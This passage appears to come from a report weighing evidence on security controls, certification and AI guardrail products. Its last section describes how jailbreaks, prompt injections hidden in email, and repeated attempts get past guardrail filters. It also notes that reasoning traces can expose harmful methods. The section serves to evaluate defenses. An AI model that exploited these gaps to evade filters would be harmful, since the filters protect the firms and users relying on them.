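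The 2025 claims fit that explanation. At-Bay recorded no ransomware claims that started with an email, and credits filters that now remove overtly dangerous content. But 82% of its financial fraud claims started with an email. A filter can block what it was designed to block while losses shift to messages it was never designed to catch. At-Bay sells a competing email security service, so it benefits from describing older filters as outdated, but that doesn't explain why email stopped being a source of its ransomware claims.

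### Partial deployment and unwatched alerts

More recent studies have measured how much of a firm a product covers. *Endpoint detection and response* (EDR) is software that looks for suspicious behavior on each computer and can block it. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms were 10% less likely to have a breach for each additional 25% of their computers that had EDR. If those reductions compound, firms with EDR on all their computers would be about 27% less likely to have a breach than firms with it on a quarter of them. Firms whose MFA could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker MFA.

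These comparisons are more useful than a yes-or-no answer because most firms now answer "yes". Among Marsh's clients, the share with EDR rose from 82% to 91% between the 2023 and 2025 reports, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Insurance Portal reports that Marsh's analysts also found EDR seemed to work best when firms used it in blocking mode as often as possible. An AI guardrail left in inspect-only mode lacks this blocking function.

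At-Bay's evidence on EDR comes mainly from attacks by Akira, a ransomware group that targeted many SonicWall users in 2025. Among the At-Bay clients that fell victim to Akira, 60% had a leading EDR product. The only victims that avoided full encryption also had a service whose staff monitored and responded to alerts around the clock. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or on weekends, so it makes sense that unmonitored software often failed. Target had a similar problem in 2013, when it did not act on security alerts.

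These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. As with Verizon's breached clients, the 60% means little without knowing what share of all clients had EDR. At-Bay found that 91% of Akira cases involving SonicWall devices in the third quarter of 2025 ended in full encryption. The claim about monitoring therefore rests on the remaining 9%, and At-Bay doesn't say how many of the encrypted firms also had monitoring. The data can also understate the benefit of monitoring, because a team that stops an attack early may prevent a claim, leaving no record of the success.

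At-Bay sells this kind of monitoring and advertises that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025. Readers can't work out how many claims to expect without knowing how many customers there were and how many of them used SonicWall. Although At-Bay sells monitoring, its *3 Key Takeaways From the 2025 InsurSec Report* argues that many businesses probably have enough security products already and need to put more effort into running them.

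### Does implementation matter more than purchase?

Woods and Seymour similarly conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. They therefore oppose laws requiring specific controls and prefer public services that help firms find and fix weaknesses, such as the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

The 2025 results on EDR coverage support Woods and Seymour's argument, but their strongest number, 5.58 for hardening, does not, because it comes from a yes-or-no question about whether a firm's tools enforce secure settings. The VPN results also complicate the argument, since they suggest that the choice of product can matter a great deal. Woods and Seymour accept this and recommend technology that is secure by design over security products added later.

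A bigger difficulty is separating the effect of careful implementation from the effect of being a careful firm. Marsh found that organizations that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, even though the rehearsals mainly cover what to do afterward. The exercises may lead firms to fix problems, as Marsh believes, or well-run firms may hold more exercises. Woods and Seymour acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed were designed to establish cause and that none was a randomized trial. They argue that a correlation is still worth acting on when several studies find it and it has a clear technical explanation. Fast updates and a smaller attack surface meet those criteria better than anything else in the review.

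Woods and Seymour have both worked for Coalition, whose claims report is one of their 18 studies, although their article declares no conflict of interest. Coalition scans the internet for exposed systems, so it has something to gain from the view that exposure is the main problem. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that so much industry data favors routine maintenance over products that someone could sell.

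Insurers also offer clients security help, such as scans, training and advice. They ought to want it to work, because they pay when it doesn't. In *The Technologization of Insurance* (2021), Talesh and Cunningham concluded that insurers' new technology had changed how they price and sell policies, but that its effect on clients' security was largely symbolic. Their study drew on 60 interviews with people in the cyber insurance field, observations at industry conferences and a large commercial dataset.

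The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are insurance companies, disagrees and says the evidence suggests that insurers do influence their clients' security. An insurer can require a client to install a product as a condition of coverage, and the rise in EDR and MFA adoption may partly reflect this. But the client could satisfy the insurer by buying the product and installing it on only half of its computers. To answer Talesh and Cunningham, insurers would need to publish claims for clients who used their services and for similar clients who didn't, along with the number of firms in each group.

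## Before-and-after studies of certification and auditing

Researchers have followed certified hospitals and workplaces in the United States for several years, alongside similar ones that were never certified. In India, economists chose at random which factories would get a reformed audit.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

To test whether a certificate reduces breaches at hospitals, researchers might start with *matching*, which pairs each certified hospital with a similar uncertified one. A common method is to pair hospitals with similar *propensity scores*. A hospital's propensity score is the estimated probability that a hospital of its size, location and type of owner would seek the certificate.

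Matching can use only the characteristics that somebody recorded, so the paired hospitals may still differ in other ways. *Difference-in-differences* removes part of that problem by comparing how much each group changed. Here are some invented numbers:

| | Breaches in the year before | Breaches in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hospitals that got certified | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 matched hospitals that didn't | 8 | 12 | +4 |

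Breaches at the certified hospitals didn't fall, and afterward both groups had the same number. Either fact alone would suggest that the certificate did nothing. But breaches rose by four at the other hospitals, so without the certificate the first group would probably have gone from 12 to 16. The estimated effect is

(12 − 12) − (12 − 8) = −4,

which is a quarter of the 16 expected breaches.

This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. That condition fails if hospitals apply after an unusually bad year. Suppose the certified hospitals normally had eight breaches a year, and the 12 in the year before they applied were bad luck. Without the certificate, they would have gone back to eight and then risen by four like everyone else. They would have had 12 anyway, so the certificate prevented no breaches. Researchers can check for this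 problem by seeing whether breaches in the two groups rose and fell together in earlier years. It's harder to rule out that a hospital hired a better security chief just before it got certified.

### Hospitals that attested to "meaningful use"

The best-studied certificate in hospital security came from a US program that paid hospitals to use electronic health records. To be paid, a hospital had to attest to "meaningful use" of the records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) grouped the requirements for Stage 1, the first level, into five areas. One was privacy and security, and the other four concerned care and public health.

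A Meaningful Use attestation didn't mean that a hospital was secure. BreachExchange's *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation* describes a lawsuit that accused the health provider Kettering of attesting falsely. The court ruled that a breach didn't make the attestation false, citing CMS guidance that providers need not "fully mitigate all risks" before attesting.

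Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, combined matching with difference-in-differences to see what happened to breaches at hospitals that attested to Stage 1. The results depended on the kind of breach:

- Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term, but there was no further improvement the following year.
- Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later.
- Breaches by malicious insiders showed no link with attestation.

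A selection effect alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. If careful hospitals were more likely to attest, they should have had fewer breaches of every kind, and accidental breaches shouldn't have risen first. The result for outsiders fits a one-time improvement, such as encrypting every laptop. It doesn't show that the benefit wore off, since hospitals could have kept the gain without improving further. The result for malicious insiders is weaker evidence than it looks, because these breaches are hard to detect and a study could easily miss a small effect.

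The rise in accidental breaches may have come from the electronic records themselves. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, estimated that introducing electronic records roughly tripled a hospital's risk of a breach of patient information, mostly through accidents. Pursuing meaningful use, which they examined separately from attesting to it, multiplied the risk of accidental breaches by about 1.8 but had no significant effect on the total number of breaches. Both increases were larger at bigger hospitals.

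So the program asked hospitals to protect their data but also paid them to put more of it where a careless employee could expose it. Similarly, when a firm buys a guardrail so that it can launch a chatbot, the guardrail may well make the chatbot safer, but the firm could still have more incidents than it had without a chatbot.

The timing of attestation also makes the program hard to study. By November 2011, 833 hospitals, or about 14%, had attested to Stage 1, according to KLAS's *Meaningful Use Attestation 2012* (2012). These early adopters were probably better organized than most. By 2015, 90% of the 4,043 hospitals that reported to the program had attested to Stage 2, according to *Hospital Selection of Public Health Measures in Medicare EHR Incentive Program*. As more hospitals attested, fewer were left to compare them with, and those that remained were increasingly unusual.

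An earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), analyzed data from 243 hospitals. Because breaches can affect compliance as well as the other way around, it estimated both effects together. It found that complying with security rules significantly improved actual security at hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference at those with mature ones. This would make sense if compliance works mainly by making organizations fix neglected basics. But the study measured *perceived* compliance, and hospitals may misjudge how compliant they are.

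### Two classes of hospital that nobody observed

Angst and colleagues tried to test whether symbolic adoption, in which an organization adopts a practice but changes little about its daily work, explains why security spending often disappoints. They used a database that covered about 80% of US hospitals and grew from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013. They found 938 breaches over those nine years. They also counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and iris scanners.

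Hospitals with more technology had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible explanation is that hospitals buy technology after a breach. The researchers averaged each hospital's technology count over the whole period, so a purchase in 2010 could raise the average of a hospital breached in 2006. To check for this, they compared technology in one year with breaches in later years, and the results barely changed. They suggest instead that advertising advanced security may attract hackers, or that hospitals with more technology have more data worth stealing.

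Angst and colleagues then used a *growth mixture model*, which assumes that the hospitals belong to hidden groups. The model fits two typical paths of breach risk over the nine years and estimates how likely each hospital is to be on each path. In one group, which they labeled "substantive" adopters, risk rose from 2005 to 2006 and then stayed roughly flat. In the other, which they labeled "symbolic" adopters, it kept climbing. They concluded that security technology prevents breaches only for substantive adopters, and only after at least a year.

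Their estimates don't support that conclusion. Within each class, the model is

log-odds of a breach = *a* + *bS* + (*c* + *dS*)*t*,

where *S* is the number of technologies and *t* is the number of years since 2005. (Odds are the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach, and log-odds are their logarithm.) One more technology therefore changes the log-odds by *b* + *dt*. In the substantive class, *b* was 0.38 and *d* was 0.02. By 2013, when *t* was 8, each additional technology went with odds of a breach about 70% higher. In the symbolic class, *b* was −0.12 and *d* was 0.06, which makes the odds about 40% higher in 2013. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but none of them shows technology reducing breaches in the substantive class.

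The two classes differ in overall risk, which isn't the same as a difference in the technology's effect. Angst and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They had predicted that risk would fall among substantive adopters, but they report that it didn't, and they describe the benefit as avoiding a loss.

The symbolic class also seems to have been small. Its estimated probability of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the substantive class's, yet only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, or 2%, had a breach that year. If the model predicts roughly the right total number of breached hospitals, the symbolic class can't have included more than about 5% of hospitals. Symbolic adoption may be much more common, but if so, this class leaves out most of it.

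A bigger problem is that the model sorted hospitals by their breach histories. This is like a teacher who calls students "lazy" because their grades fell, then reports that lazy students' grades fell. Angst and colleagues never observed whether a hospital trained its staff, configured its software properly or read its alerts.

Their independent evidence is that other characteristics predicted a hospital's class. They expected from theory that symbolic adopters would be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, slower to adopt new technology and part of smaller hospital groups, and all six predictions were right. They also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but those hospitals were more often in the substantive class. The researchers' explanation, that teaching and research require good computer systems, is reasonable, but they offered it only after seeing the result.

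The six successes aren't decisive either, because these characteristics could affect breaches in other ways. An old, small hospital may have outdated computers and little money, even if its staff take security seriously.

Wattal and colleagues, in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, got a more encouraging result from over 3,000 hospitals between 2010 and 2015. They studied hospitals that joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records with other providers. Membership isn't a certificate, but it gives a hospital partners who could suffer from its mistakes. Joining reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35% and led hospitals to adopt more security software. The reduction was larger in states with security laws for these exchanges and at hospitals with complex clinical systems. The researchers used matching, difference-in-differences and *instrumental variables*,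 which are outside influences that make some hospitals more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise affect their breaches.

### What a breach count leaves out

All these hospital studies count only breaches that somebody discovered and made public. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered. A certificate may change that share, which could bias the results. If the share were the same at every hospital, the missing breaches would only make the results less precise.

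Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 breaches a year and discovers 10 of them. After certification, better controls cut the true number to 80, and better monitoring raises the share discovered to 15%. The hospitals now report 12 breaches, a 20% increase, although the true number fell by 20%. Difference-in-differences can't correct for this, because discovery improved only at the certified hospitals and at the same time as security.

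Employees who have just had privacy training are more likely to report that they sent a file to the wrong person, which could explain part of the early rise in accidental breaches at hospitals that attested to meaningful use. The later fall is harder to explain this way, unless staff stopped reporting their mistakes.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one breach. When a hospital group suffered a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it for every hospital in the group, reasoning that most groups share an index of patients. One incident at a large chain can therefore add dozens to a year's total, which may be why the count rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007. This counting rule is also part of the reason they counted 515 hospital breaches from 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study of the same years found only 234 hospitals with a breach.

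The same choice could have shaped the two classes. Other things being equal, a for-profit hospital's odds of being in the symbolic class were about 83 times those of a nonprofit hospital. Attitudes toward security would have to differ enormously between the two groups to produce that gap. It could arise much more easily if a few for-profit chains had breaches late in the period and each breach was counted once for every hospital in the chain.

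### A randomized trial of auditors in Gujarat

Pollution is easier to check than security because a second person can measure the same chimney again. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used repeat measurements to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for SOC 2 reports and payment-card scans. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some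 auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
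- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulates (small particles in smoke), they reported that 93% of the factories in the comparison group were within the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% were over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

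Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old rules. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference came from the rules and not from a few unusually honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

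The regulator rarely punished factories that were slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. This explains why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that it mattered, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus separately. They also point out that the rechecking engineers might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year trial could easily miss.

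The Gujarat study is the strongest evidence in any field covered here that an auditor's incentives change what the auditor reports. It makes leniency a more likely explanation for why payment-card scanners passed a shop despite finding flaws in it. The study's result about pollution applies less well to security. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but many readers of a SOC 2 report can only refuse to buy from the company. Many security controls also can't be remeasured the way a factory's chimney emissions can, though an independent tester can recheck an AI guardrail by sending it the same harmful prompts the vendor's auditor used, along with new ones.

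Duflo and colleagues compared two kinds of audit, so their trial doesn't show whether an ordinary audit is better than none. But when auditors report almost every factory as compliant, their reports probably put little pressure on the worst ones.

### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

Workplace safety certificates are a closer match to security certificates. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety, later replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it required an organization to have certain procedures but didn't set a level of performance, so a factory with a high injury rate could still be certified.

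Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. They found that workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification reduced all injury and illness cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

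The injury data is a major strength of the study. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview about an earlier version of the study, explains that the government surveys about 230,000 workplaces a year and that private employers must answer by law. The data also covers individual sites, so an uncertified factory can't dilute the results of a certified one owned by the same company. Ten certification bodies supplied just over 1,300 certificates. The main analysis used only about 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, presumably because many sites weren't in the survey both before and after certification. LRQA and BSI both sell certification, so they had reason to publicize the result, but the researchers got the injury counts from the government.

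*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification in a sample of 211 US manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly linked.

A Spanish study had much less favorable results. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones and found only a loose relationship between certification and accidents. Certified companies averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at uncertified companies, a difference that could be due to chance. The average rate of fatal accidents was about 13 times as high at certified companies, a statistically significant difference.

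Certification is unlikely to have caused those deaths. Certificates were more common in dangerous industries, where companies have more need to show they are safe. The fatality figures are also averages across companies, so small firms can distort them. One death at a certified company with a single employee would account for most of the certified group's rate. The study compared companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether any of them had become safer.

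The American and Spanish results are therefore compatible on the effect of certification but differ on who seeks it. Safer workplaces applied in the United States, while certificates clustered in riskier industries in Spain. A buyer can't assume that a certificate marks a careful company just because it did in another country or industry.

The 20% reduction is good evidence that a standard for management procedures can prevent harm even without requiring a particular result. That makes a benefit from ISO/IEC 27001 more plausible, but it may not be the same size, because criminals who can't get through a firm's email filter may switch to invoice fraud, while a guard on a cutting machine keeps working after workers get used to it. The injury studies also don't support attributing anything like the 92% gap in Cyber Essentials claims to the certificate.

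If certification reduced breaches by 20%, security researchers would struggle to detect it. In the data that Angst and colleagues used, about 2% of hospitals had a reported breach in a typical year. A group of 300 hospitals would therefore have about six reported breaches a year, and a 20% reduction would mean about one fewer.

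## Tests of AI guardrail products on benchmarks

Guardrails are easier to study than rare breaches, because a tester can send thousands of harmful prompts to a guardrail in an afternoon and count how many get through. As in the BuggyCart experiment on payment-card scans, the tester knows the right answers in advance. This measures detection well, but it doesn't show how much harm a guardrail prevents, and the scores depend heavily on which prompts the tester chose.

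### Scoring a guardrail

A benchmark is a collection of prompts or responses, each labeled harmful or harmless. Testers run every item through the guardrail and compare its verdicts with the labels to get its false negative rate (the share of harmful items missed) and false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). Instead of the false negative rate, many benchmarks report the detection rate, which is 90% for a guardrail that misses 10% of harmful items.

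Neither error rate means much without the other. A filter can achieve a false negative rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false positive rate of zero by blocking nothing. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Qwen3Guard, a freely available filter, has a middle category called "controversial". *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests when "controversial" counted as harmful, but only 82.3% when it didn't. The stricter setting flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in the test, but the test left out borderline requests, where a strict setting probably produces most of its false positives.

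Some benchmarks combine the two kinds of error into an *F1 score*. If *P* is the share of flags that are right (precision) and *R* is the share of harmful items caught (recall), then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common harmful items are in the test, so a benchmark F1 score doesn't apply to a firm's own traffic.

### A million requests, 100 of them harmful

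Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

The guardrail stops 90 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 0.9% of its flags are right, or about one in 112. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate, then

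precision = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to only about 8%. If one request in ten were harmful, 91% of the original guardrail's flags would be correct. Benchmarks usually contain an even larger share of harmful items. On a test with 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, the same guardrail would raise 990 correct flags and three false alarms. Its F1 score would be 95% on that test, compared with 2% on the million requests.

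Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. A customer who sees "please rephrase your question" loses a few seconds, but one whose bank's chatbot refuses to discuss a stolen card has a serious problem. If the firm has people review every flag, at a minute each, the reviews will take 168 hours. The reviewers will find nothing wrong in 111 of every 112 cases, which is likely to teach them to dismiss alerts, as Target's staff apparently did in 2013.

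The guardrail can still be useful despite its low precision, because it reduces the share of harmful requests from one in 10,000 before screening to about one in 99,000 among those that pass.

### BELLS-O: 33 systems on the same tests

BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues first released in June 2026 and updated in November, is the broadest independent comparison. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor. The comparison covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including commercial products, free filters and general-purpose language models used as judges. All the general-purpose models got the same short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

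For the main test, the researchers collected 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, from weapons of mass destruction to plagiarism, plus 300 harmless ones. They wrote some themselves, took others from existing collections and had an AI model generate the rest. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored 97%, far ahead of the other systems. The model that generated the requests was a modified Mistral model, so the researchers suspected that the small model was recognizing the style of a related model. After they had another model paraphrase the generated requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

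The table shows some of the results for harmful requests. The researchers repeated this test five times, except for Microsoft's product, which they ran once.

| System | Kind | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Free filter | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
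| Lakera Guard (default settings) | Commercial filter | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free filter | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Free filter | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Commercial filter | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Free filter | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

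If a firm says only that it has a guardrail, that guardrail could therefore be catching nearly all plainly worded harmful requests or fewer than one in five. Paying for a product did not guarantee quality, since a free filter ranked first.

The averages also hide large differences between types of harm, so a buyer needs the scores for the harms it is worried about. Microsoft's filter caught at least 88% of requests involving hate speech, sexual content, self-harm or harm to minors, but only 13% of privacy violations and 7% of requests for help with hacking. The filter seems built to detect offensive content, and might suit a children's game much better than a coding assistant. OpenAI's service caught 95% of requests about physical harm but 38% of those about scams and other manipulation.

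For ordinary misuse, the best filters are very good value. Running Qwen3Guard on a million requests would cost about $129 in computing time if it handled them one at a time, and about $4 in large batches. Those figures leave out staff time and idle machines, but they are far below the cost of most security products. GPT-5.2 would cost about $490 and take five times as long per request. The 0.0% false positive rate comes from 300 harmless requests, which are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

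The results changed when the researchers disguised the requests with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. On four collections of jailbreaks, GPT-5.2 caught an average of 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. All five dedicated detectors in the test flagged more than 25% of harmless requests.

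These false positive rates depend on what the testers count as a mistake. Waibl and colleagues labeled harmless questions as harmless even when they were worded like a jailbreak, so flagging one counted as a false positive. A vendor could reasonably reply that its product is supposed to flag such wording, and that few real customers write that way. That reply doesn't apply to the main test, where Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of plain, harmless requests.

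The dedicated products did better than general-purpose models at detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that try to take over a model. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% of them with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not injections.

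The wording of a model's instruction can matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate trial on all 1,400 harmful and harmless requests, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The newest general-purpose models in BELLS-O date from early 2026, so current ones may do better. However, among models from the same developer, newer or larger ones mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks.

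### The same filter on other tests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 free guardrail models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. It also had four language models respond to the prompts, and tested the guardrails on both the final responses and the *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. When asked how to get a weapon through airport security, a model can explain the method in its reasoning and then refuse in its final response. A guardrail that checks only the final response misses that explanation, which is a problem if the application displays or stores the reasoning.

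The average F1 score was 76% for prompts, 71% for final responses and 66% for reasoning traces. The most balanced model for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, had an F1 score of 91%. It missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would raise about 91,000 false alarms in the million-request example, and only one flag in a thousand would be correct.

TRACE also tested whether guardrails could identify the passage that made an item harmful, which would help people review flags. Even the best explanations had less than 15% word overlap with the reference passages. This measure is harsh because a correct explanation in different words scores badly. Three AI models chose the labels by majority vote, and people intervened only where the models' supporting quotations didn't match the text, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

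ShieldGemma 2B made opposite kinds of errors in the two benchmarks. In BELLS-O it missed 82% of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. In TRACE it flagged harmless items much more often than it missed harmful ones. Different prompts are unlikely to explain such a large reversal, so the two teams probably ran the model with different instructions or thresholds. A buyer can't assume that a published score applies to the version it installs.

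Microsoft researchers found another large gap. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three free guardrails on 13 public collections and averaged the results, giving each collection equal weight. The guardrails missed 46%, 49% and 59% of harmful items. Two of them had done far better in BELLS-O:

| Filter | Caught in BELLS-O | Caught in CorrectGuard | Harmless items flagged in CorrectGuard |
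|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 54% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 51% | 6% |

The results probably differ mainly because the tests contained different kinds of attack. Only three of the 13 collections consist entirely of harmful requests or jailbreaks, while four consist of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. A filter trained to recognize requests for weapons may not flag an email telling an assistant to forward somebody's messages. Waibl and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing most specialized filters only on the task they were built for. Both results are useful, but the lower numbers are more relevant to a firm whose agent reads email.

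Faulkner and colleagues also point out that firms often can't measure errors on their real traffic, because privacy rules stop people from reading customers' messages. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether a guardrail's verdict was right, using ten labeled examples from other collections. For the weakest guardrail, GPT-5.4's judgments were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. The benefit varied a lot between collections, so the method could help a firm find likely mistakes but wouldn't give it a dependable error rate.

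### What vendors advertise

Lakera has advertised a false positive rate as low as 0.1–0.2%. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, trace this figure to Lakera's own benchmark, with settings tuned for each customer. They work for Constellation Network and were promoting a rival product, so they had a motive to make Lakera look bad. Waibl and colleagues had no such motive and also measured much higher rates.

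Goehausen and Sousa also collected third-party measurements, including one from a 2025 benchmark by Palit and colleagues. The table combines these measurements with results from BELLS-O.

| Harmless items | Source of the measurement | Share that Lakera Guard flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera's own benchmark, tuned settings | Lakera | 0.1–0.2% |
| Deepset's prompt-injection collection | Palit and colleagues | 0.7% |
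| Deepset's prompt-injection collection | Waibl and colleagues | 16.0% |
| NotInject, a test for excessive blocking | Third party cited by Goehausen and Sousa | 12.4% |
| Harmless prompts from WildGuard | Third party cited by Goehausen and Sousa | 17.4% |
| Ordinary requests | Waibl and colleagues | 20.3% |

At Lakera's rate of 0.1–0.2%, a million harmless requests would produce 1,000 to 2,000 false alarms, compared with 203,000 at the 20.3% rate Waibl and colleagues found. They used the default settings, so Lakera's figure could still be accurate for a customer whose settings it has tuned, but customers should not expect it on the first day.

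The two Deepset results may reflect the threshold trade-off. Palit and colleagues found an F1 score of 82.3% along with the 0.7% false positive rate. If they used the same 662 prompts as Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard must have caught about 71% of the injections. In BELLS-O it caught 91.6% and flagged 16.0% of the harmless prompts. The product seems to have become much stricter between the two tests, or the testers used different settings. A vendor could advertise either version with one impressive number, the low false positive rate for the first or the high detection rate for the second.

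Goehausen and Sousa report that their own product, Gate, caught 95.4% of attacks with a 1.0% false positive rate across 16 public collections. They repeatedly trained Gate on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, so its training included other items from the same collections. In tests that excluded a whole collection from training, Gate scored well below the average on one collection.

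They also didn't run Lakera Guard themselves. They compared Gate with Lakera Guard's published scores after adjusting Gate's threshold to match Lakera's false positive rate on the same data, which they acknowledge makes Gate look slightly better than it should. The version of Gate that customers get has had additional training, so the scores may not apply to it. They deserve credit for disclosing these limitations, because vendors rarely do so in their marketing.

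Another vendor, Guardrails AI, published an index comparing 24 systems in 2025. Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own products came top in most categories. That could be because the products are good, or because vendors tend to design tests around the problems their products address.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Almost all of these tests use a fixed list of prompts. Attackers who can keep trying until something works get past filters much more often than the prompts on such a list do. If a filter detects 95% of the listed prompts, a persistent attacker's chance of success can therefore be much higher than 5%. Goehausen and Sousa add that many public prompt collections are probably in the training data of the models behind today's filters, which could raise scores further.

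BELLS-O also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, agents that take actions, and real customer traffic. Its main test uses only clear-cut requests, so a firm whose customers ask about medicines or self-defense could have many more false alarms than the test found. Results also vary by language. On jailbreaks translated into less common languages, the general-purpose models had a median detection rate of 80%, compared with 17% for the dedicated detectors. TRACE covers only English and Chinese, and nearly every guardrail did better in Chinese, so results in English, whether good or weak, may not carry over to other languages.

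Some harms, such as incorrect information, fall outside every category. The filters don't check whether a response is accurate, so Waibl and colleagues didn't check this either when they built their collection of harmful responses. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy would pass all of these tests.

Few studies measure harm both with and without a guardrail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, did this for robots in a simulated home. They used 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that could start a fire, and five kinds of jailbreak. Without a guardrail, 48% of the attempts on average ended in the intended hazard, compared with about 20% with several of the guardrails.

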